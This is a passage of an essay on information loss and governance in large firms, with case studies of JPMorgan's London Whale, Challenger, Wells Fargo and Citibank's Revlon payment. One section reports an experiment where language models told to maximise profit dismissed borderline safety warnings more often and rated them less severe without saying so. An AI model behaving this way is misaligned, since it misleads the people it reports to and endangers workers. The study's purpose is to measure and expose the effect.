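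Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's contribution was to let the loss change over time. They simulated a single link between a boss and a perfectly honest, obedient worker. The boss gives orders and asks questions, and each message loses a little information at random. Her next questions depend on her slightly wrong picture of the work, so the answers are slightly less relevant, which makes her picture worse. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control held up for a while and then collapsed suddenly, unpredictably and permanently. In the other two, control stayed high but collapsed when they ran the simulation for longer. This is their basis for claiming that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

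The paper also reports that an earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse. In that version, the quality of the worker's answers fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's questions. The researchers thought this result unrealistic, so they raised one term in the equation to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The collapse then appeared. The experiments give some reason for the change, but the researchers adjusted the model until it produced the result they expected, and they say that it proves nothing. The boss in the simulation also has no auditor, few sources besides her one worker, and no access to the shop floor. A boss with an auditor, more sources or access to the floor can correct her picture of the firm before it becomes very inaccurate.

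Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested Williamson's ideas about how size harms a firm on 784 publicly traded American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as the main year. Williamson had listed four harms: employees feel little connection with the firm's purpose, senior managers become insulated from reality, large firms cannot reward individuals well, and information becomes distorted between levels. Canbäck found that together these harmed performance, with the strongest evidence for insulated managers and weak rewards. The evidence for distorted information was inconclusive, since a pattern at least that strong would turn up by chance alone about one time in five (p = 0.212).

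Canbäck's study is the only one of these works that compares the theory with data on real firms. It fails to confirm the part of the theory that matters most here, but it is a weak test of that part. Canbäck measured distortion by the number of levels in a firm, which he could find for only 386 companies. Firms choose how many levels to have, and a firm whose managers pass information on well can add more levels with less harm. Comparing tall and flat firms therefore can't separate the harm done by extra levels from the skill of the firms that have them. The finding about insulated managers has a similar problem, because Canbäck inferred insulation from the age of the company and how long its officers had worked there. Old companies with long-serving officers did grow more slowly, but they may do so for many reasons other than poorly informed managers.

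### Deliberate filtering

Williamson's basic argument holds even if everyone is honest. An agency problem arises only when a subordinate both knows more than his boss and wants different things. If he knows more but wants the same things, she can leave the decision to him. If he wants different things but knows no more than she does, she can give an order and check that he follows it. When both conditions hold, she has to rely on information from someone who gains by misleading her.

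McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, based a theory of firm size on private information alone. A subordinate who alone knows how hard a job is can exaggerate the difficulty and keep the benefit, as money or as an easier life. His boss can recover some of that benefit by paying him less than the full value of what he produces, but then he has less reason to produce. The resulting inefficiency depends on the length of the firm's hierarchy and eventually limits the firm's size. A firm with many levels could therefore be inefficient even if every message arrived exactly as its sender wrote it.

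Knowledge also affects who really decides. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because it is usually better for her than guessing or doing nothing. Suppose she has time to inform herself about one decision in ten, and he informs himself about nine in ten. Then she makes 10 per cent of the decisions and he makes 81 per cent (nine tenths of the remaining nine tenths), although she has formal authority over all of them.

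An executive could take back control by studying more of the decisions herself. But Aghion and Tirole argue that a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so closer oversight can leave the two of them knowing less in total. This is a problem for the view that executives can govern by approving and refusing proposals. An executive who relies on an informed subordinate can choose only among the proposals he brings her, and he can withhold those he doesn't want her to consider. She can still dismiss him, which helps if she learns of bad results.

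One remedy is to rely on measurements instead of subordinates' reports. This works until the measurements affect the subordinates' income. Suppose a company finds that the number of customer complaints is a good guide to which branches are badly run, and starts paying branch managers a bonus for having few complaints. A manager can earn the bonus by improving the service, or by telling staff not to log calls that end politely. Head office can't easily correct for this, because some managers hide more complaints than others and it doesn't know which ones. A low count may now mean a good branch or a dishonest manager. The count was a better guide before managers had a reason to change it. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply "Goodhart's law" to targets of every kind.

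### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value follows the risk that companies will fail to repay their debts. Its positions were so large that they disturbed the market, and the unknown trader behind them was nicknamed "the London Whale". He worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had about $350 billion of surplus deposits to invest. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces the losses upward through the bank. The staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, many of which existed only because British rules required firms to tape calls about trading. Four former London employees central to the affair declined to be interviewed, so their side appears only in those records and in the bank's notes of its own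 interviews.

The reporting line had six levels. Julien Grout, a junior trader, worked for Bruno Iksil, the head trader, who worked for Javier Martin-Artajo. Above him were Achilles Macris, who ran the London office, Ina Drew, who ran the whole Chief Investment Office, and Dimon, the chief executive.

The office changed how it calculated the portfolio's daily value. Dealers quote a range of prices for a derivative each day, and the office had normally used the midpoint. From late January it used prices nearer the end of the range that made its losses look smaller. Grout entered the prices, and for five days in March he also kept a spreadsheet of the difference between them and the midpoint prices. By March 16 the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year, which would have been $593 million at midpoint prices.

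Iksil knew about the gap. On March 16 he told Grout on a recorded line, "I can't keep this going", and he thought their supervisor wanted to wait until the end of the month to correct it. Martin-Artajo knew as well, since Grout had sent him the spreadsheet the day before. The bank's own task force later found that a trader had set the favourable prices at his manager's direction. On March 23 Iksil told Martin-Artajo that the day's loss was between $300 million and $600 million, depending on the prices they used, but the office reported $12.5 million.

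The evidence about Drew is less clear. An email sent to her on March 20 described a "lag" of $600 million to $800 million in the portfolio's results and called it material. She told the Subcommittee that she did not see the email at the time, and that nobody told her about the false prices, although she held a long meeting about the portfolio the next day. She first said she had learned of Grout's spreadsheet in late April or early May, and later said she had learned of it in July, after leaving the bank. She ordered the traders to stop on March 23. If her account is true, she understood enough to halt the trading without knowing how much it had lost. But by then the portfolio was too big to sell quickly, and most of the $6.2 billion loss came afterwards.

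People outside this reporting line found signs of the problem without the traders' help. JPMorgan Chase's investment bank held some of the same derivatives and valued them differently from the Chief Investment Office. The firms on the other side of the trades saw the difference too, and their disputes with the office over how much collateral it owed them reached $690 million. When Martin-Artajo and Macris accused the investment bank of using bad prices to hurt them, Daniel Pinto, one of its senior executives, asked whether they had any evidence and whether the investment bank's clients were disputing its prices. The clients were not. Asking the Chief Investment Office whether its counterparties disputed its prices would have exposed the problem within weeks.

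On May 10 the bank's Controller, who was responsible for the accuracy of its accounts, noted that the office had reported about $500 million less in losses than midpoint prices would have given, but accepted its valuations as "consistent with industry practices". According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank told investors the same day that its disclosure controls, the procedures meant to bring important facts to the people who sign the accounts, were effective. The bank changed its view of the valuations in June, when investigators listened to the recorded calls and heard traders disparaging their own prices. In July it added $660 million to its first-quarter losses.

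Other warnings reached the top. In January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit for Value-at-Risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in a day under ordinary conditions, and the news reached Dimon. The Chief Investment Office then hurriedly adopted a new model that immediately halved the figure, which ended the breach, and the traders bought more. The bank later found that the new model had formula errors and that staff had been typing data into it by hand, and it went back to the old one. In February another measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which employees in the office dismissed as "garbage". From January to April the portfolio exceeded its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. Managers regularly received reports of these breaches, but mostly ignored them or raised the limits.

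A target also distorted what the bank's leaders saw. In December 2011 they told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that regulators use to decide how much capital a bank needs. Instead of taking the obvious step of selling risky assets, the traders bought more derivatives that they expected to offset the ones they had, which increased the total. Meanwhile the office's lead analyst pressed colleagues to help him classify the trades so that the total would be as low as possible, and one of them warned him not to put this in emails.

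On April 13, a week after journalists identified the office, Dimon dismissed the affair as "a tempest in a teapot". The Subcommittee concluded that he already knew the portfolio was large and complex, had lost money for three months in a row, and would be hard to sell. If the bank's account of its investigation is right, he did not yet know that the first-quarter figures were wrong.

The directors seem to have heard much less. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses* reports the board's view that nobody had passed the dangers upward. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor, where escalation means passing a problem to someone more senior. The board's account is probably true but incomplete, and directors have an interest in giving it, since nobody can blame them for ignoring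 a warning they never received. The task force was also in an awkward position, because its leader, Michael Cavanagh, was a senior executive at the bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noticed that the task force's report described its views of Dimon as consistent with his own conclusions about himself, and suspected flattery.

The traders reported $161 million of a $593 million loss, so almost three quarters of it was missing before the figure left their office, unlike the steady loss of a few per cent at each level that Williamson described. Reports of the limit breaches passed through every level intact, but hardly anyone acted on them. The sceptic can fairly cite the false prices as evidence for premise 2. The breaches instead suggest that leaders may see the sign of a serious failure and still accept a reassuring explanation from the people who caused it. The explanation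 was persuasive partly because the office had made money for years, including about $400 million in 2011 from a single bet on credit derivatives.

### AI models as messengers

Companies have begun to use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to filter information for managers. A model can read every incident report in a factory and flag the ones that need attention. It might hold back less than an employee would, because it has no job to lose. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) tested whether ordinary business instructions could make such a model play down bad news.

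In an experiment, So gave eight models the role of an assistant reporting to the finance chief and the board of a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document containing a borderline warning. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator remarked that four was still below five, the threshold for telling the board. In each document, an expert inside the company gave a similar reason not to worry. Some models received only the role and the company's policies. Others also received a paragraph stating that their main objective was to maximise profit and that the company would judge them both on not raising routine matters and on not missing serious ones.

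Across 3,600 trials, the profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. When So spelled out the consequences of both missing a hazard and raising a false alarm, that share still fell, to 66 per cent. More than 99 per cent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit instruction. But with the instruction, they rated the same events as less severe, and a manager who read only the rating could not tell that the instruction had affected it.

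The effect differed greatly between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed risks over 15 points more often when told to maximise profit, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. In a separate test with four models, telling them to maximise efficiency or growth had much the same effect as telling them to maximise profit, and an instruction about safety alone had almost no effect. According to So, this is evidence that the models were doing more than following orders, because models that only followed orders should have become more cautious when told to care about safety. But the models may already have been about as cautious as the documents warranted, in which case a safety instruction would have changed little.

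The experiment's findings don't extend to obvious dangers, which every model reported whatever its instructions. Each trial also involved a single document in an invented company, and the models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026. In a small follow-up, o4-mini almost stopped responding to the profit instruction when it had more time to reason, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. But So's instructions were milder than the pressure a real company might apply. The documents were also of the kind that matters most in practice, because managers need more help with ambiguous problems than with obvious dangers. The London traders' superiors, for example, faced a series of breaches that each had a plausible excuse.

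Williamson's arithmetic applies to models too. If warnings had to pass through three models in turn, each deciding independently at So's average rates, 41 per cent would reach the board when the models had no profit instruction and 22 per cent when they had it. Copies of one model would tend to stop the same warnings, so the loss might be smaller. It may also be right to stop some warnings, since a board cannot read everything. But a firm could also use a model to remove levels of reporting. An executive who can question a model that has read the original documents gets her news through one summary instead of five, and she can open the documents when an answer seems odd.

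She can also test a model in a way she cannot test a manager. To find the effect, So gave the same model the same document with and without one paragraph of instructions, and any company could do this with its own model and reports. Drew could not have had Martin-Artajo value the same portfolio with and without being accountable for the losses.

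## Failures that nobody planned or foresaw

At least three people in JPMorgan Chase's London office knew that the portfolio's reported prices hid its losses, and their superiors could have learned this from any of them. Premise 3, the claim that firms do things nobody intended, raises the worse possibility that a failure may come from the way a firm's parts fit together, without any employee seeing it coming. Even honest reports would then contain no warning.

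### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody planned and that is hard to infer from its parts. For example, a motorway traffic jam can form without an accident when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front, until cars further back have to stop. No driver wanted a jam, and studying one driver alone might not reveal that jams happen. The operations that Huising's teams mapped were also emergent, because they resulted from a series of sensible local repairs by employees and nobody had designed the whole. Those operations mostly worked, so emergent behaviour is not always a failure.

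People often confuse emergence with the unintended consequences of a deliberate order. Suppose a manager tells call-centre staff to finish every call within four minutes, and they start hanging up on customers with difficult problems. The manager did not plan this, but it follows from one instruction, and anyone who had worked in the call centre could have predicted it. In his classic 1936 paper on such effects, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that people fail to foresee them for reasons including ignorance, error, and too strong an interest in the immediate result to consider what else will follow. Merton's title used the narrower term "unanticipated", which excludes bad side effects that a manager foresees, does not want, and accepts anyway.

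When employees plan misconduct, as the London traders planned their prices, and hide it from their superiors, it can also look unplanned to those at the top of the firm.

These failures need different remedies. A manager can avoid many unintended consequences by asking the staff before giving the order, and can catch hidden misconduct with a check that the culprits don't control. Neither will reveal an emergent failure in advance, because no one foresees it and there is no misconduct to find. So the most useful question about any failure is whether someone inside the firm already knew. If someone did, either the knowledge never reached anyone able to act on it, or it reached them and they dismissed it.

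### Accidents without a culprit

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, makes the best-known case that some failures are emergent. It begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps supplying the reactor's cooling water stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver any because someone had left two valves closed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened but then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Thinking that the reactor had too much water when it had too little, they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, but the operators had only minutes to work out what the faults meant together.

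Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that one step follows another before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

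He also thought that such a system needs two kinds of control that no organisation could combine well. People on the spot must be free to improvise when unexpected interactions occur, but tight coupling requires strict procedures set from the centre.

Most of a company's work has more slack than running a reactor. A clerk who sends a wrong invoice can usually correct it next week. Perrow himself argued in a 2010 article that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident, because executives had warnings and pursued their own interests anyway.

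In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained how an organisation can drift into disaster without a sudden combination of faults. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which killed seven astronauts. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the rubber rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. They analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. They then treated similar damage on later flights as normal, and when worse damage appeared they widened the range they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them to meet a schedule.

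Neither failure was entirely unforeseen. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but the senior officials who made the final decision did not hear of it. Engineers had also foreseen the most dangerous step in the accident at Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example. In 1977, a relief valve at another American plant had stuck open in the same way, and the operators there had made the same mistake, without serious harm. Engineers at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but it had not done so when Three Mile Island failed.

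A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, offered the main reply to Perrow. In the 1980s they studied organisations that, by his theory, should have had many accidents but had very few, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew landed jets on a moving deck about once a minute, although many of them were about twenty and soon moved on. The researchers found that the crew followed the chain of command in quiet periods, but in busy ones decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because one organisation switched between central procedures and local judgement as conditions required.

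These organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In a story that researchers often repeat, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

This research is limited because the group chose organisations that were already reliable. It shows that high reliability is possible, not that an ordinary company could achieve it by copying a carrier's habits. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined American control of nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent record, and found many close calls and units with reasons to conceal their errors. A company also has competing aims. A carrier's captain gains nothing if sailors stop reporting lost tools, whereas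 a branch manager whose pay depends on sales may prefer not to hear how the staff made them.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank had instructions to pay $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring of $1.8 billion in loans, most of which were not due for another three years. Instead it sent the lenders about $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money.

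Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, described the steps in a 2021 opinion. Some of the lenders were exchanging their old loans for new ones. The bank's software, Flexcube, could not settle with only those lenders. Staff therefore had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and direct the principal (the sum originally lent) to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank.

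To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter the wash account in three fields on the screen, "front", "fund" and "principal". The contractor in India who entered the payment filled in only "principal". A second contractor checked his work, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, noting in an email that the principal was going to the wash account. All three believed that one field was enough. The software, Flexcube, displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but they expected this because the interest was supposed to leave. Staff discovered the error the next day during a routine review and at first suspected a fault in the software.

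Some lenders returned the money, but others refused to return about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, partly because they had good reason to think the payment was deliberate. He wrote that it would have been "borderline irrational" to believe that such a sophisticated bank had made an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 2022. The payment also contributed to a regulator's order against the bank, according to Banking Dive.

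This looks like one of Perrow's accidents. An awkward workaround, a confusing screen and a vague warning were each tolerable alone, and the money was gone within hours. But according to Citibank's own manual for the software, all three fields had to show the wash account. So someone in the bank knew the rule, and the three people handling the payment could see the screen, but nobody had both pieces of knowledge at once. The failure was not emergent by a strict definition, because anyone who compared the manual with the screen could have predicted it.

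The three approvals gave less protection than the bank probably assumed. If three people each miss one error in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss one in a million. But if they share a false belief about the software, the second and third checks catch none of the errors it causes. A simpler check would have worked better. The payment was more than a hundred times what the lenders were due, so a person who saw only those two totals could have stopped it without knowing anything about Flexcube.

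### Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts

Between January 2011 and March 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules, for example by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's independent directors investigated, and their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) traces the misconduct to the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. A law firm working for them interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

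The Community Bank, under Carrie Tolstedt, set sales goals that rose every year. Its leaders called some of them "50/50 plans", meaning that they expected only half of the regions to succeed. Daily reports ranked managers against one another, and bonuses and promotions depended heavily on sales. Each year's goal was based on the previous year's total, including the accounts that nobody wanted. Suppose a branch opens 100 accounts, ten of them unwanted, and its goal rises by 10 per cent a year while customers' demand stays at 90. To meet its goal, it must open 20 unwanted accounts in the second year and 31 in the third.

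The bank's attempt to measure quality led to a new kind of misconduct. The bank tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, and at one point it gave bankers credit for a new current or savings account only if the account held $100. Some bankers met the requirement by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one without permission, a practice that became known as "simulated funding". Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts opened between 2011 and 2015 that may have involved it.

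The directors found little sign that senior managers had ordered any of this. In a review of 1,341 investigation records, only nine employees accused a district manager, one level above the branch, of explicitly directing misconduct, although junior staff often blamed their branch managers. The fake accounts were therefore mainly an unintended consequence of the goals, but Tolstedt herself had foreseen the risk. In 2004 she wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that banks which paid staff on sales per day alone were "asking for trouble".

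Wells Fargo's internal investigators had also connected the cheating to the bank's sales goals. They counted 63 cases of "gaming" in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. In August 2004 one of their managers reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager described two other banks that had changed their incentives and then dismissed far fewer people, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its goals. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several people in the Community Bank, but the directors found no evidence that it went further. A memorandum sent to Tolstedt that December left out the report's findings. The bank did not abolish the goals until October 2016.

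Regional executives objected repeatedly, especially on the West Coast. Tolstedt's senior staff treated their complaints as haggling over targets or as an excuse for poor management, called the unwanted accounts "slippage", and thought some slippage was a normal part of selling. In 2015 one regional leader was still urging colleagues to fight including extra current accounts in the goals, predicting that "one day we will be asked why it was part of the goal process".

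Vaughan's account fits how executives responded to the dismissals. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the division was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff each year for sales misconduct, and he and Tolstedt took this as proof that nearly everyone was honest. A colleague found the figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. Stumpf and Tolstedt did not consider that it covered only people the bank had caught, or that a different 1 per cent each year adds up. The bank's auditors similarly rated the controls "Effective" in 2013 because staff found violations and dismissed those responsible, but the auditors had not asked why there were so many violations.

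The board received much less information. In May 2015 its Risk Committee asked for the total number of dismissals and was told of about 230, from one investigation. Internal Investigations had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations in the division over 2013 and 2014. Emails suggest that Tolstedt and her risk officer had the 1 per cent estimate deleted from a draft of the presentation, saying it was unreliable. The directors learned the figure of 5,300 from a settlement with a regulator in September 2016.

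The directors have an interest in this part of the story. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such inquiries independent in name only, and points out that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw this one. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. But the evidence about 2004 embarrasses the whole bank, so the directors had little apparent reason to exaggerate it.

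### Did someone already know?

The table sorts the failures described so far by what people inside knew beforehand.

| Case | What someone inside knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GMAC affidavits | The signers knew that nobody read the files | No correction until the lawsuits |
| London Whale prices | Traders knew the size of the gap | They kept it within their office |
| *Challenger* | Engineers feared the cold | The top officials did not hear their advice |
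| Wells Fargo accounts | Investigators identified the cause in 2004 | Executives dismissed the warnings, and the board got partial figures |
| Revlon payment | The manual gave the correct procedure | The three people involved did not know it |

Only the Revlon payment comes close to emergence. The other cases support premise 2, about distorted information, more than premise 3. This partly supports the view that large firms can be governed, because a firm can do something about information that exists but doesn't reach the right people.

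This sorting is biased, however, because investigators work backwards from a disaster, and among hundreds of thousands of employees someone will have worried about almost anything. Before 2014, Wells Fargo's managers sent the board a quarterly list of the main risks, typically 20 to 40 of them, and sales misconduct was not among them. The inquiry did not count the warnings about things that never happened, so we cannot know whether the bank's leaders could have picked out the right one. The defence that they could not have done so is weak for Wells Fargo, where the same warning recurred for over a decade with rising numbers attached, but it might be strong for a firm that received one worried email.

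### Whether complexity itself causes failures

Case studies can't show whether complicated firms fail more often, because researchers choose firms that failed. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021), in *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, used a change in American law to test this. From 1933 the law largely separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, such as shares and bonds. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let some banking groups own securities subsidiaries, but capped the share of the subsidiaries' revenue that could come from the restricted kinds of business. It raised the cap to 25 per cent at the end of 1996, and Congress removed it in 1999. Groups that had already moved beyond banking were the most likely to expand as the limits were lifted.

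The researchers therefore compared the change in losses at those groups with the change at groups that had stayed in banking. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend common to both. They used a commercial database of publicly reported operational losses, which come from failures such as fraud, improper sales and processing errors. The main analysis covered 347 groups and compared their losses in 1994–1996 with those in 2000–2002.

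Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang's 2016 draft of *Business Complexity and Risk Management* reports that groups that had stayed in banking had 0.01 more loss events a year after the change, and that the increase was 0.243 greater in the diversified groups. Total losses also rose about 65 per cent more in the diversified groups. Ozdagli, Chernobai and Wang's 2018 slides on *Business Complexity and Risk Management* show that groups that owned securities subsidiaries had about 1.5 more events a year than the comparison would predict, while the other diversified groups had only 0.05 more. Those figures imply that roughly one diversified group in eight owned a securities subsidiary, and that these groups account for about four fifths of the average effect.

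The result held after an adjustment for each group's size, and no similar divergence appeared between 1991–1993 and 1994–1996, before the main change in the law. Losses rose in the groups' old banking business as well as in the new ones, which suggests that managers had less attention for every part of the group. The database contains only events that became public, and large, varied banks attract more lawsuits and journalists, but the result also held after an adjustment for media coverage.

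The researchers attribute the extra losses to poor management rather than a deliberate gamble for higher profits. Their conclusion changed over time. The 2016 draft found that the diversified groups' profits and market value had improved, which would fit a gamble. By 2018, the researchers found no significant change in profits and a gain in market value that had disappeared by 2003–2005. These later results make mismanagement more likely, but failing to find higher profits is weaker evidence than the rise in losses.

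On average, about four years passed between the start of a failure and the loss it caused. Profits from a new business can therefore appear well before the damage, and a board that judges executives by annual results may reward them for those profits.

The study does not show that these failures were emergent. Most fraud has at least one person who knows about it, and complexity may make it easier for that person to hide it. The 2016 draft calls Wells Fargo a good illustration of the danger of complexity, but this is unconvincing because opening current accounts is among the simplest things a bank does, and the trouble came from the sales goals and the division's independence. An extra failure every eight months also does not mean that nobody could govern these groups.

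"Complexity" in this study means a variety of businesses, and other kinds of complexity may have different effects. In *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk*, Correa and Goldberg distinguish variety of business from the number of legal entities and the spread across countries. They argue that complexity can increase a bank's risk by worsening agency problems or reduce it through diversification, and that the balance may depend on the quality of the bank's governance.

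### Can a firm know what no employee knows?

In the Revlon case, the bank had the knowledge that would have prevented the mistake, but in separate places. American courts have had to decide whether a firm in that position "knows" the whole. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) explains the doctrine of collective knowledge, under which a corporation is treated as knowing the sum of what all its employees know, even if no single employee knows that much.

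Its usual source is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and the bank reported none of his. Some employees might have known about the withdrawals and others about the rule, without anyone knowing both. The trial judge told the jury to add the employees' knowledge together. The jury convicted the bank of knowingly failing to report, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

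The argument for the doctrine is that large firms routinely divide up knowledge. If the law counted only what one person knew, a firm could reduce its liability by making sure that no one knew much, and it would have less reason to combine what its employees knew.

One objection is that crimes and frauds usually require a guilty state of mind, and combining what innocent people know does not create one. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case under a law against making false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not prove intent by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", according to Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010). The government had to show that employees had deliberately avoided the truth or recklessly disregarded it. Courts still use the collective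 knowledge doctrine only occasionally, according to Covington.

The doctrine also describes firms badly. It implies that a bank with 300,000 employees knows almost everything about itself and knows more each time it hires someone. It also implies that Citibank "knew" it was sending the money to the wrong place. But combined knowledge that no single person holds cannot lead anyone to stop a payment.

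The Bank of New England decision contains a more defensible idea, that a firm may be at fault for flagrant indifference to its legal duties. A court can ask whether managers made a reasonable effort to explain the rule to the people who needed it, without treating the firm as if it had a mind of its own. An employee's honest mistake at a screen would not count as flagrant indifference, but repeatedly ignoring warnings that staff did not know the rule might.

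## What boards see and what the law asks of them

Directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores warnings, but they usually hear of those warnings from her or her subordinates. When Wells Fargo's directors asked about dismissals for sales misconduct, managers gave them only a partial figure. The main reply to the sceptic is that governing needs less than full understanding. That reply is weaker if directors rarely learn enough to use their powers, or if the law lets them ignore what they learn.

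### What reaches the directors

Most directors work for the company part time. In 2025, 86 per cent of the directors of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were independent, according to the search firm Spencer Stuart (2025), which roughly means they had no job at the company or other close tie to it. Nearly a third of them were current or former chief executives, so they knew how large firms work in general. They sat on an average of 2.1 public company boards.

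Directors spend about five or six hours a week on each company. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports a survey in which this rose from under 250 hours a year to over 300 in a decade. Spencer Stuart (2024) found 242 hours a year. Both figures are self-reported. At 300 hours each, the ten JPMorganChase directors other than Dimon would spend 3,000 hours a year on the bank. Its 318,512 employees work something like 570 million hours a year, so these directors have about one hour for every 190,000 hours of work. Directors of such a large bank may well spend more time than average, but if they spent twice as much, they would still have only one hour for every 95,000 hours of work.

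Before each meeting, directors receive a set of papers called the board pack. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides 2026), a guide for British and Irish company secretaries, puts the average pack at 220 pages in 2025, up 27 per cent since 2019. Directors still set aside about four hours to read it. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, also by Pantelides, estimates that a director can read up to 30 pages an hour, so four hours would cover at most 120 pages, a little over half of the pack. At companies with revenue above $600 million, the average pack was 294 pages, and committee papers brought the total to nearly 600.

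These figures come from Board Intelligence, which sells help with board papers and so has an interest in finding them too long. It also worked on an American study, described in Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026), which found that directors can receive 300 to more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings. At half of the organisations in that study, directors had said the papers were too long, which is harder to attribute to a vendor's interest.

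A board gets its papers from the executives whose work it judges. The company secretary, who organises the board's business, collects the papers and often prepares the agenda. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) quotes one secretary as saying, "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there." Another secretary told Pantelides that her team did not review the papers. She said that was the job of the executive who sponsored each paper, and that executives generally did not have the time.

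A board can therefore miss a warning that is in its papers. A finance chief described some papers to Pantelides as "saturation bombing", in which the writer puts down everything he knows, hoping some of it will be relevant. A long paper also protects its writer, who can later say he told the board about the problem on page 180. In Pantelides's surveys, 54 per cent of respondents agreed that their board pack buried the key messages.

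Board meetings are short and fairly infrequent. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 in 2015, although committees meet separately and do much of the detailed work. Pantelides found that the average meeting at companies with revenue above $100 million lasted 3 hours and 48 minutes and covered eleven items, or about 21 minutes each. In a survey for Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53 per cent of directors said they did not often receive real-time data between meetings. If a serious failure starts the day after a meeting, a board without such data may not hear of it until the next meeting, about seven weeks later, unless a manager chooses to report it sooner.

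### When outsiders help

Companies appoint outside directors because an executive on the board would have to judge his own boss, the CEO. Outside directors do not owe the CEO their careers, but they know less about the firm and rely on the CEO for much of what they learn. They cannot easily solve this problem by spending more time at the company because, as Sikora points out, too much time there raises doubts about their independence.

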